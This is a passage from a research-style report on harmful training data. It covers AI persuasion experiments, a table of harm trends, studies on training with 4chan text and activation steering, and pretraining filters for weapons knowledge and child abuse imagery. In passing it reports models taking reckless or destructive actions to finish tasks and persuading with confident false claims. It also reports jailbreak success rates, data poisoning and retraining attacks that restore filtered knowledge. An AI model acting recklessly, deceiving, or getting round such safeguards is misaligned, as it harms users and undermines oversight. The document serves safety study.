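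The researchers then looked at why the AI was more persuasive than human debaters. The AI wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. The limit also reduced checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups in the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were nearly as likely to suspect an honest persuader of lying as a dishonest one.

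In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Someone running a scam could use the same skill.

AI systems have very likely become more persuasive as they have become more capable, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that early systems were on average no more persuasive than people. Their own experiments compare AI with humans, not weak models with strong ones, so they don't measure how fast persuasiveness has grown. The effects also fade. Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. The total harm may therefore depend more on how many conversations people have with persuasive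 AI than on how persuasive each conversation is.

Models could have learned some of this from propaganda and scam letters, but the experiments suggest they don't need much of that material. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade mainly by giving information, and it seems to have won through speed, fluent writing and a wide supply of facts or supposed facts. An encyclopedia and a large collection of ordinary arguments would provide a lot of that. Stating false claims with confidence looks most like a fault picked up from human text, and models varied widely in accuracy.

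### Harm without a malicious user

A model can also cause harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour as about equal to Opus 4.8's, slightly worse than Mythos Preview's and better than that of every other earlier Claude model. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task. Anthropic rated the risk of its models causing serious harm by acting badly on their own as very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview.

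A more capable model can behave better and still be riskier, because people give it more access and its mistakes can do more damage. If bad training brought out a villainous persona in such a model, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment, the persona would have all of the model's abilities. Rewards for finishing tasks could also lead a model to take reckless shortcuts.

The table below gives the date each piece of evidence appeared. Trends can reverse, as they did on TruthfulQA, so the older rows are less reliable guides to current models.

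| Harm | Direction as models or datasets grow | Main evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | No clear trend | Anthropic: 2.3% to 4.1% across five models | June 2026 |
| Copying training text | Up with size on the same data, unclear for current models | Carlini and colleagues: 19 points per tenfold increase in size | 2022 |
| Open prejudice | Little change across recent Claude models | Anthropic: similar results on bias and integrity overall | June 2026 |
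| Hidden prejudice | Unclear | *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*: dialect affects judgements of people | 2024 |
| Hateful captions | Up in the larger of two datasets, perhaps because of looser filtering | *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*: higher rates in LAION-2B-en than in LAION-400M | 2023 |
| Data poisoning | No harder as models grow | Souly and colleagues: 250 documents enough up to 13 billion parameters | October 2025 |
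| Helping novices in a laboratory | Small and uncertain benefit from 2025 models, possibly larger now | Hong and colleagues: 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without | February 2026 |
| Helping expert attackers | Up, by the developer's own judgement | Anthropic: significant help from Mythos 5 without safeguards | June 2026 |
| Attacking software | Up without safeguards, down with them in one test | Anthropic: working exploits in 8.8% of attempts by Opus 4.8 and 88.4% by Mythos 5 | June 2026 |
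| Persuasion | Up since early systems, at an unknown pace | Hackenburg and colleagues: 4.6 points ahead of elite debaters | 2026 |
| Harm without a malicious user | Behaviour mostly better, risk higher | Anthropic: risk very low but above that of models before Mythos Preview | June 2026 |

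## Does harmful text have any use in training?

Harmful text probably has some use in training. It can help a model recognise abuse, and in small experiments it made models easier to steer away from producing abuse, though only if developers did that steering after training. The evidence mostly concerns insults and hate speech, and none of it supports training on child abuse images or weapons instructions.

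### Recognising abuse

A moderator might use a language model to find threats among millions of posts, and a teenager might paste a message into a chatbot and ask whether it is a threat. Both need a model that can recognise abuse written in slang or in coded terms for a group of people. Text about abuse, such as news reports and advice for victims, can teach a model some of this, but it often describes abuse without quoting it.

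Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested whether filtering weakens this ability. They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 with different amounts of text removed. They chose what to remove using Perspective, a program that scores text from 0 to 1 for profanity, insults, threats and hostility towards groups, so "toxic" means something different here than in Mendu and colleagues' audit. Perspective would probably give a polite scam letter a low score and could give a novel full of swearing a high one.

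The researchers then fine-tuned each model to detect hateful or offensive text and tested it on four collections. They also measured how readily the models produced toxic text. The table shows the average change compared with a model trained on all the text.

| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Detecting toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
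| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Filtering toxic text out of the training data weakened the detection of such text, but it reduced toxic output far more. With a cutoff of 0.5, toxic output fell by about a third and detection scores by less than 2%. The strictest filter lowered detection scores most on examples designed to fool hate-speech detectors. The score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on the hardest collection, but only from 91.1 to 90.2 on an easier one. This matters because moderators need the most help with abuse that is hard to spot.

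The smaller changes in detection could be noise. Longpre and colleagues trained only one model per dataset, and their two sets of results for unfiltered C4 differ by 1.9 points on one collection. The strictest filter also removed 39% of the text, so part of its effect could come from the model having less text to learn from. Having less text probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because a quality filter that removed more than half of C4 slightly improved detection.

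Useful text can come from books as well as hate forums. In the Pile, another dataset in the study, books had the most profane and sexual content of the sources compared. Removing them lowered detection by 1.3%, though this too is small enough to be noise. Longpre and colleagues recommended that developers prioritize detection in pretraining and reduce toxic output with later methods.

### Adding 4chan posts to C4

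In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the bolder claim that training on more toxic text can make a model's final output less toxic. They pretrained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up 0% to 25% of the data in steps of five points. The total ranged from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained two models on each mixture.

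The experiment used C4 as a dataset with almost no toxic text, but Mendu and colleagues classed about 2% of its pages as toxic. The experiment therefore compares training on a little harmful text with training on much more, and can't show what would happen with none.

Without further treatment, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 20%. The researchers then steered the models by adjusting their activations during text generation, much as Wang and colleagues did with the toxic persona feature. In each model, they shifted the activations of 30 of the 384 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, away from the direction associated with toxicity. They used three strengths of steering.

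Each model continued 3,000 prompts from Toxigen, which are about groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people, and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, which are unfinished passages meant to draw out toxic text. Perspective rated the continuations for toxicity, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column of the table gives the average prediction penalty per token on ordinary web text, so a higher number means more damage to the model's general abilities.

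| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity on Toxigen (0–100) | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts (0–100) | Penalty per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
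| 10% | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Comparing the untreated 0% model's Toxigen score of 41.40 with the strongly steered 10% model's 2.63 would be misleading, because steering also helps the 0% model. Strong steering also did a lot of damage to the 10% model, raising its perplexity from about 14 to about 25 (equivalent to its penalty of 3.23).

It is fairer to compare models that steering damaged by similar amounts. With weak steering, the 10% model was much less toxic than the 0% model on Toxigen (16.25 against 36.30) and somewhat less toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (20.09 against 24.83). Medium steering of the 10% model did about as much damage as strong steering of the 0% model. In that comparison, the 10% model was still much less toxic on Toxigen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 against 13.33). The 4chan text therefore gave a clear advantage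 on Toxigen but an inconsistent one on Real Toxicity Prompts.

Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, may provide the best support for the claim. After this training, the 0% model scored 29.67 on Real Toxicity Prompts and the 10% model scored 13.02, with nearly equal penalties of 2.71 and 2.73. On Toxigen, they scored 38.86 and 27.45. Companies use similar methods in post-training, so this result is probably more relevant to commercial models than the steering result. Fine-tuning on example answers alone gave the 10% model an advantage of only about two points on each test.

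Li and colleagues also tried to jailbreak the models with an automated attack. It succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful prompts against the strongly steered 0% model and on 38.5% against the strongly steered 10% model. That difference of 15 prompts could easily be chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models.

Steering worked best on models whose training data was 10% 4chan text. With larger shares, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed lower than in the steered model trained without 4chan text. Nothing suggests that 10% would be the best share for a larger model or a different forum, and Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the right amount by experiment.

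### A more separate direction for toxicity

Li and colleagues think 4chan text helps because it gives the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for some concepts must overlap. If toxic text is rare in the training data, the direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with the direction for a common and harmless concept. Steering the model away from toxicity would then disturb the harmless concept too.

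They measured this overlap, which they call entanglement, as

entanglement of feature i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over every other feature j

where each v is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if a feature's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. With an entanglement of 0.8, moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 8 units along some other feature's direction.

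To see whether more examples reduce entanglement, the researchers trained tiny models on artificial sequences. Three rules each cycled through the same four symbols in a different order. One rule might produce ABCDABCD, for example, and another ACBDACBD. Each rule produced four distinct sequences, depending on the starting symbol, which made 12 features in all. The models had only four dimensions to represent them. Even the most even arrangement of 12 directions in four dimensions has an entanglement of

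√((12 − 4) ÷ (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43

Entanglement was around 0.8 for features with plenty of examples. It was higher when a rule supplied few of the training sequences, and it fell towards the average for the other features as the researchers added more sequences from that rule. They trained ten models on each mixture, so this pattern is unlikely to be due to one unusual run.

The researchers didn't measure entanglement directly in the larger models, so it is less clear that the same thing happened there. Instead, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each attention head's activations to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. On average, the probes were about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate in a model trained on 25% 4chan text than in one trained on none. The gain is small, but the model trained on 4chan text also had more heads with unusually accurate probes. Those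 heads matter most because the researchers steered only 30 heads.

However, a clearer representation can't fully explain the results, because the models' ability to detect toxic text kept improving as the 4chan share rose to 25%, while steering worked best at 10%. Li and colleagues also didn't train a comparison model on an equal amount of harmless forum chat, so some of the benefit might come from the short, informal style of 4chan posts rather than their toxicity.

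Post-training can also separate harmful behaviour from the rest of a model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing the parameters most involved in harmful answers greatly reduced such answers in models with full safety training. In a model without explicit safety training, removing them either failed to reduce harmful answers or significantly damaged other abilities. Extra toxic text in pretraining may therefore be less useful to a developer who already does thorough safety training.

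### Later support and contrary results

Nobody appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment with a much larger model. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) provide the closest support in *Safety Pretraining*, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. They gave the models safety training, then trained them further on harmless maths problems, which weakened the safety training. After that, a model pretrained on ordinary web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for one pretrained only on the safest text.

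Their filter kept only text with the lowest of six risk scores, so it also removed discussions of sensitive subjects. The model may have done worse because it lost those discussions, rather than because it lost toxic text. Maini and colleagues lowered the rate to 20.0% by adding refusals, moral lessons and rewritten versions of the riskier text, so raw abuse isn't the only way to teach a model about harm. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used a model to rewrite 4chan posts, removing the toxicity while keeping facts.

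Experiments by Tice and colleagues offer some support too. Their model pretrained with extra text about badly behaved AI behaved better after post-training than the ordinary one did. They also found that filtering out text about AI helped little once they had included documents about well-behaved AI. Leaving some bad examples in the data may therefore do little harm if the model also gets enough good ones.

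*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that removing the 3.39% of training sentences that were toxic or hateful significantly reduced bias in very small models and slightly hurt their performance. Removing an equal number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but didn't reduce bias as much, so the toxic sentences themselves contributed to the bias. These results don't conflict with those of Li and colleagues, because the study measured bias during pretraining, and Li and colleagues also found that toxic text made models worse before any treatment.

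The damage from harmful examples is clearer when they come late in training. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports training pretrained models further on harmless examples, either alone or with a small proportion of unsafe ones. On one test, adding the unsafe examples raised the rate of unsafe responses from 32.0% to 40.7% in an 8-billion-parameter model. The rate also rose on the other two tests and in both of the smaller models. The case for including harmful text in pretraining therefore doesn't justify using it later as an example of how to answer.

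Developers generally haven't adopted the idea of adding toxic text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering harmful and sexually explicit content before pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, say that most leading developers do at least basic filtering.

### The benefit depends on later treatment

The untreated 10% model was more toxic than the untreated 0% model, by about 8 points on Toxigen and 15 on Real Toxicity Prompts. A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep steering on. If it releases the model's parameters, anyone who downloads them can run the model without steering and get the more toxic version.

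Preference training is harder to leave out because it changes the model's parameters, but its effects aren't permanent. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) notes that even limited fine-tuning on harmful examples can substantially weaken safety training. A model may still represent a request as harmful after it has stopped refusing such requests, so better recognition of abuse doesn't guarantee better behaviour.

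A clearer direction for toxicity could also help someone who wants abusive output, because reversing the adjustment would push the model towards toxicity. Li and colleagues didn't test whether their 4chan models were easier to steer that way.

### Weapons instructions and child abuse images

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, suggest a reason to treat weapons instructions differently from abuse. They distinguish a model's propensities, such as a tendency to insult people, from precise knowledge, such as the steps in a laboratory procedure. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words, even if it never trained on a hate forum. Precise technical knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing them can leave the model unable to supply it. This is a hypothesis, but it would explain why filtering has worked better against dangerous knowledge than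 against toxicity.

Working instructions for making weapons are dangerous in themselves. If a developer trains a model on them and then teaches it to refuse to share them, the model still contains the instructions, and one successful jailbreak may be enough to extract them. Making the model somewhat easier to steer wouldn't be worth that risk.

A model may be able to recognise a request for harmful instructions without having been trained on those instructions. Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They pretrained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on text with the medical words and phrases hidden, then trained it to refuse medical questions. It refused new medical questions about twice as often as a model pretrained with nothing hidden, and it did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often.

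They think this worked because the model only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. A hateful remark is harder to identify this way because its words are mostly familiar. When Rathi and Radford removed whole medical documents instead, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Models trained on filtered text also had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might be able to block a whole subject but not precisely block parts of it.

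Training on child sexual abuse images is objectionable however the model behaves, because each image records a crime against a child and possessing a copy is generally illegal. The 4chan experiment involved only text, so it provides no evidence that training on these images would make an image generator safer. Such training could also make the generator better at producing more of them. Child protection organisations can already find known images by hash matching, which doesn't require training a general-purpose image generator on them.

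The argument that a model needs harmful text to recognise harm is stronger for grooming messages, because a chatbot that talks to children should notice when a child describes an adult using grooming tactics. But police and charities publish descriptions of these tactics, and a model can learn from those. If real messages are necessary, an organisation with legal access to them could train a separate classifier and keep the messages out of the chatbot's training data.

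## What happens when harmful material is removed before training?

Removing specialised technical text before training can keep a language model from learning much about a dangerous subject, with little measured damage to its other abilities. It also makes the missing knowledge slow to restore. Removing pictures of children from an image generator's training data has been much less effective at preventing it from producing abuse imagery. Filtering affects only what either kind of model learns in pretraining, so a user may be able to supply the missing material later.

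### Filtering biology text

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether filtering training data could stop a model from learning biology that might help somebody make a weapon. The researchers used the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test, as a relatively harmless substitute for that knowledge. Specialists wrote the test's questions about knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need, such as which modified viruses carry genes into cells efficiently.

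The filter first used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects, and a simple program searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of them to need further checking. A small classifier then read the other 8% to separate documents about the dangerous subjects from those that only shared some of the same words, as a hospital leaflet might. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. Filtering took about a day and a half in total on 80 chips.

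For most of pretraining, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, 8.4% of the total, because they preferred removing too much to removing too little. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a filter from the study caught 98% of the target text but that only 44% of what it flagged was target text. A developer using such a filter would therefore lose more harmless documents than dangerous ones.

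The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, replacing the removed text so that every model had the same amount. They trained the unfiltered model until it scored about 50% on WMDP-Bio. Guessing at random would score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the ordinary test is a poor measure of knowledge. The researchers made two better versions, one that dropped questions other models could answer from the options alone, and one that hid the options and measured which answer the model gave the highest probability.

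On the version without a list of answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but above chance, possibly because they had learned general tricks for such tests. The researchers found no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge, everyday physical reasoning and reading. But these models were weak by the standards of 2025, so the tests couldn't reveal damage to abilities that only stronger models have.

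### Retraining the filtered models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on the subject that was filtered out. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of this fine-tuning. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still substantially resisted it after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text, or roughly one token for every 1,800 in their original training.

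The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions before any tampering. But its protection quickly wore off when the team fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles, which contained none of the target biology. The same fine-tuning did not improve the filtered models' biology scores. A company adapting a circuit-broken model to its own documents could remove the safeguard by accident.

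Ten thousand steps of retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, so somebody able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. Finding suitable text may be harder. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would presumably take more expertise to collect. But a government could easily afford $200,000, and nobody has established how much dangerous text an attacker would need.

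The team also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false information about the dangerous subjects. This gave no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The false documents may have taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess better.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe Anthropic's attempt to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because it counts only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing:

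(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

The calculation is fair, but the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge. Its score was below the 46% that anyone could get on the biology questions by always picking the longest answer. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that filtering reduces such knowledge, but weak evidence about how filtering would affect a model with extensive knowledge. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, natural science, code or prose, though the mathematics results were noisy.

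The trouble Chen and colleagues had with classifiers may be more useful to other developers. They compared six ways of detecting weapons text, using sample documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written definition of what to flag, was the most accurate, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller classifier scored 0.94. When the researchers filtered real training data with the small classifier and used Claude as a second check, the resulting model's hazard score went up slightly, and the small classifier worked better alone. They suspect the sample documents were too unlike real ones for scores on them to predict how well a filter would work.

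They also left open whether retraining or information in a prompt would restore the knowledge. Some developers don't yet target particular dangers. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, describes removing sexual content, unneeded personal data and duplicates, but leaves detectors for individual harms to future work.

### Filtering single words

A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard an entire page about hydroponic farming, even if only one sentence mentions *E. coli*. Rathi and Radford avoided this in their experiments with medical text by filtering individual tokens. In one version, the model could read medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced each medical token, so the model never saw it. Their classifier read the text on both sides of each token, since "virus" might refer to an infection or a computer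 program.

Replacing medical tokens with a blank marker worked best. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model filtered this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was much less effective, with a result matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. The token-filtered models scored near chance on questions from medical licensing and entrance exams. They did slightly worse in biology but not noticeably worse in other subjects. When asked about health, they often wrote fluent nonsense, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

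Restoring the medical knowledge took about 13 times as much retraining text in the filtered model as in a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that tries to erase knowledge after a model has learned it. This supports the finding in *Deep Ignorance* that keeping knowledge out of a model is easier than removing it later.

Token filtering depends on good labels. When Rathi and Radford added labelling errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by removing far more text than necessary, because large models still learned the permitted subjects from what was left. But this reduced the models' general ability somewhat, and a developer who is already short of good text may not want to accept that loss.

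### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A developer may want to give dangerous knowledge to vaccine researchers but not to the public. Filtering the training data would require training two expensive models, one for each group. Shilov and colleagues tried training one model so that its biology knowledge collected in a small set of parameters, which they could then erase.

Researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, only a reserved set of parameters changed. The researchers switched those parameters off for some of the other articles so that the rest of the model would learn to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology then took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for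 a model trained with a strict filter, compared with 13 million after RMU. With this method, learning everything else took about 5% or 6% more compute.

Its main advantage is that it still works when some of the material to be removed is unlabelled. In another test, the team tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model but left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. A normal filter would have let the model learn from all of them. After the team erased the reserved parameters, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Training on the labelled text had already concentrated Spanish in the reserved parameters, so most of what the model learned from the unlabelled text went there too.

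In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in models with up to 5 billion parameters. They gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language, which a developer could switch on in any combination for a particular customer. When the labels were accurate, one training run produced results close to those of five separately filtered models.

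The modules did better than filtering when half the data had no labels. With the relevant modules off, the model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. The model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Much of the ability that remained even at 60% is probably general skill with language, which helps with predicting any text, rather than knowledge of the removed subjects. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes and didn't test what post-training would do to the separation.

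These methods have to shape a model from the start of pretraining, but Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) modified finished models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few for each token. They added new experts, trained them to take over the hazardous knowledge, and then removed them. In one version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, this lowered the hazardous biology score by 48.4 points and changed the general knowledge score by less than 3 points.

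Ordinary fine-tuning raised the hazardous score from 32.4% to 42.8% for the model with removable experts, and from 44.1% to 78.3% for a model treated with RMU. The method keeps these experts attached during fine-tuning and cuts them out afterwards, but an attacker would start from the public version, which no longer has them. The smaller increase is therefore better evidence of protection during a developer's own later training than of protection against deliberate retraining on dangerous text.

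### Rewriting harmful text

Maini and colleagues mostly wanted to change how a model behaves. Besides deleting text, they had a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 rewrite unsafe passages to explain the risks or why a claim was misleading. For example, a page recommending a starvation diet could become a page about what starvation does to the body. The resulting dataset has more than 100 billion tokens.

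The method in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also turns the most harmful passages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request, briefly explains why and, where possible, suggests something safer. It leaves other harmful passages in the data but inserts a warning at random points. A model trained on these passages learns to predict the warning along with the harmful text, which gives it some indication of which text is unsafe.

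In the retraining test described earlier, rewriting combined with refusals and moral lessons roughly halved compliance with harmful requests, while filtering alone slightly raised it. But rewriting seems a poor way to remove dangerous facts because it is meant to preserve information. A careful warning about a laboratory procedure might still explain the procedure.

*Deep Ignorance* tested some of Maini and colleagues' models. The filtered models weren't consistently harder to retrain than the unfiltered ones, and they remained vulnerable to prompts containing a series of examples. This fits the paper's distinction between tendencies and precise knowledge.

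### Removing pictures of children

Removing known abuse images from datasets is necessary but not enough to prevent new ones, because an image generator can combine concepts it learned separately. Child safety organisations have recommended also removing all pictures of children from datasets that include adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

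Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether this would work. They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding pictures of children in a dataset, using the pictures, their captions or both. The best method found 94%, so it would miss 6 million pictures in a dataset with 100 million pictures of children.

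The team then trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless stand-in for abuse imagery, a child wearing glasses, and had people judge the results. Filtering made the stand-in only slightly harder to produce with a closed model. It gave an open-weight model no protection, even when the filter had missed nothing, because someone with the parameters can train the missing concept back in.

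Filtering gave very little protection, and it also made the models worse at ordinary uses. They became worse at showing playgrounds and young women, presumably because pictures of both often include children.

The stand-in shows that removing one of two common concepts doesn't reliably stop a model from combining them, though it can't show exactly how hard abuse imagery would be to produce. Removing sexual content instead would keep pictures of children in the training data, but "sexual" is hard to define precisely. Creţu and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion 2 could still produce explicit images after its developers had removed the training images with the highest automatic scores for explicitness. An earlier experiment removed all images of people, which prevented the model from producing any pictures of them, harmful or harmless.

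### Why technical facts are easier to remove

A filter that misses a few items can still remove a rare fact completely. Suppose a fact appears in only three documents and the filter has a 94% chance of catching each one. If its mistakes are independent, it has an 83% chance of catching all three (0.94³). The table extends the calculation to a filter that catches 98%, the rate reported for *Deep Ignorance*.

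| Documents containing the fact | Chance of removing all, 94% filter | Chance of removing all, 98% filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 98% |
| 3 | 83% | 94% |
| 10 | 54% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 13% |

In practice, a filter's mistakes won't be independent, since it may miss every copy of a passage with unusual wording. Even so, it is more likely to remove every copy of a fact when there are few copies. A dangerous procedure may also involve many rare facts, and a model missing any one of them may give useless instructions. By contrast, an image generator can learn what children look like from a tiny fraction of the 6 million remaining pictures.

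Hazardous biology is also harder to restore to a model than the concept of a child. A child is a single, familiar concept that an image generator can relearn quickly, while hazardous biology consists of thousands of separate facts. Users can see at once whether a picture is what they wanted, but a beginner reading laboratory instructions may not notice that an important step is wrong.

Some dangerous knowledge will be closer to the image case. Password theft and basic fraud rely on ideas that appear all over the web, often in advice on how to avoid being a victim. A filter could remove every criminal guide and still leave a model able to write one. Roland and colleagues warn that even in technical subjects, it may be impossible to separate a dangerous ability cleanly from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

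### Looking up removed knowledge

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude wrote based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their removable parameters to have the same weakness.

Circuit breaking helped here because it interfered with both the model's memory and its use of the abstract. Combining it with filtering also gave better protection against several other attacks. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the abstract.

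Answering a question from an abstract is easy, and the researchers had asked for questions that a non-specialist could answer using the abstract. The result shows that a filtered model can read about the removed subject, but not that it can plan a complicated project from what it reads. *Deep Ignorance* also points out that anyone who can give a model a search tool could do the search without the model. That limits the extra danger when a single page holds the answer, but it's less reassuring when the work involves finding dozens of papers, noticing where they disagree and explaining them to a beginner. In the laboratory trial described earlier, everyone had the internet and few people succeeded, so access to published information was not enough.

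A company that runs its own model could even benefit from this weakness. It could offer a filtered model to everyone, let trusted users connect it to a database of sensitive research, and refuse suspicious searches. A developer can't enforce these controls once it has released a model's parameters.

### Working out removed knowledge

A very capable model might also reconstruct what a filter removed. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases scattered through training data that was meant to be English. They suggest that a much stronger model could learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that slip through a filter, or from a handful of examples in a prompt. If so, filtering would become more effective as models grew, then less effective beyond some size.

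Researchers have so far measured only the first part of that curve. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a larger effect in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues found the same up to 5 billion. In the experiment with Spanish, larger models also leaked a smaller share of the unlabelled text into the remaining parameters, although the largest model had only 64 million parameters. All of these models are far weaker than the leading ones of 2026, so the trend might reverse long before models become that capable.

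These studies also compare filtered models with unfiltered models of the same size, so a widening gap doesn't mean that a large filtered model knows less than a small filtered one. The 7,000-fold figure for medical text measures a delay in learning, which a developer could in principle overcome with enough extra computation.

How much a model can work out without the removed material probably depends on the subject. A theorem follows from its assumptions, so a model with no record of the proof might find one, as recent models have done with open problems. But people learn by experiment whether a particular mutation makes a virus spread more easily. A model could make an informed guess from related biology, and the experiments on joining facts from different sources suggest it could sometimes connect published results that nobody had put together. It would still need a laboratory, or a user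 with one, to test the guess. A model should therefore be less able to recover the results of dangerous experiments than the reasoning that connects harmless ones, though the filtering experiments above don't test this inference.

A post on the LessWrong forum page of O'Brien, who co-led *Deep Ignorance*, says that aggressive filtering may work for a while but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". It also expresses concern that companies treat filtering as a complete solution, and calls for methods that stop open-weight models from reasoning about dangerous material even when a user supplies it. The post is an informed opinion rather than a new result, but it appears on the page of someone with good reason to favor filtering.

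Rathi and Radford think filtering would still help with very capable models. A model that already knows a dangerous procedure can state it in a few lines, but one that has to work it out must first reason at length, which gives a monitoring program much more text to check. This would help a company that runs the model on its own computers, but people who download an open-weight model can run it without monitoring.

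## Does the harm outweigh the benefit?

Today's language models probably do more good than harm compared with having no AI models at all, although nobody has measured the good or the harm well enough to prove it. Whether filtering their training data would improve that balance depends on what the filter removes. Child abuse images in a dataset bring harm and almost no benefit, while ordinary medical text is clearly worth keeping. Whether to keep text about weapons depends mainly on how likely a very rare disaster is.

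To make the second comparison, we need to know which harms come from harmful training data. One test is to imagine that the developer had removed the harmful material before training. If the harm would not have happened, the material caused it. If the harm would have been rarer or milder, the material contributed. If little would have changed, the material was incidental, and the more likely cause is the product's design or the way someone used it.

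### Abuse imagery made with AI

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that in 2025 the charity's analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024.

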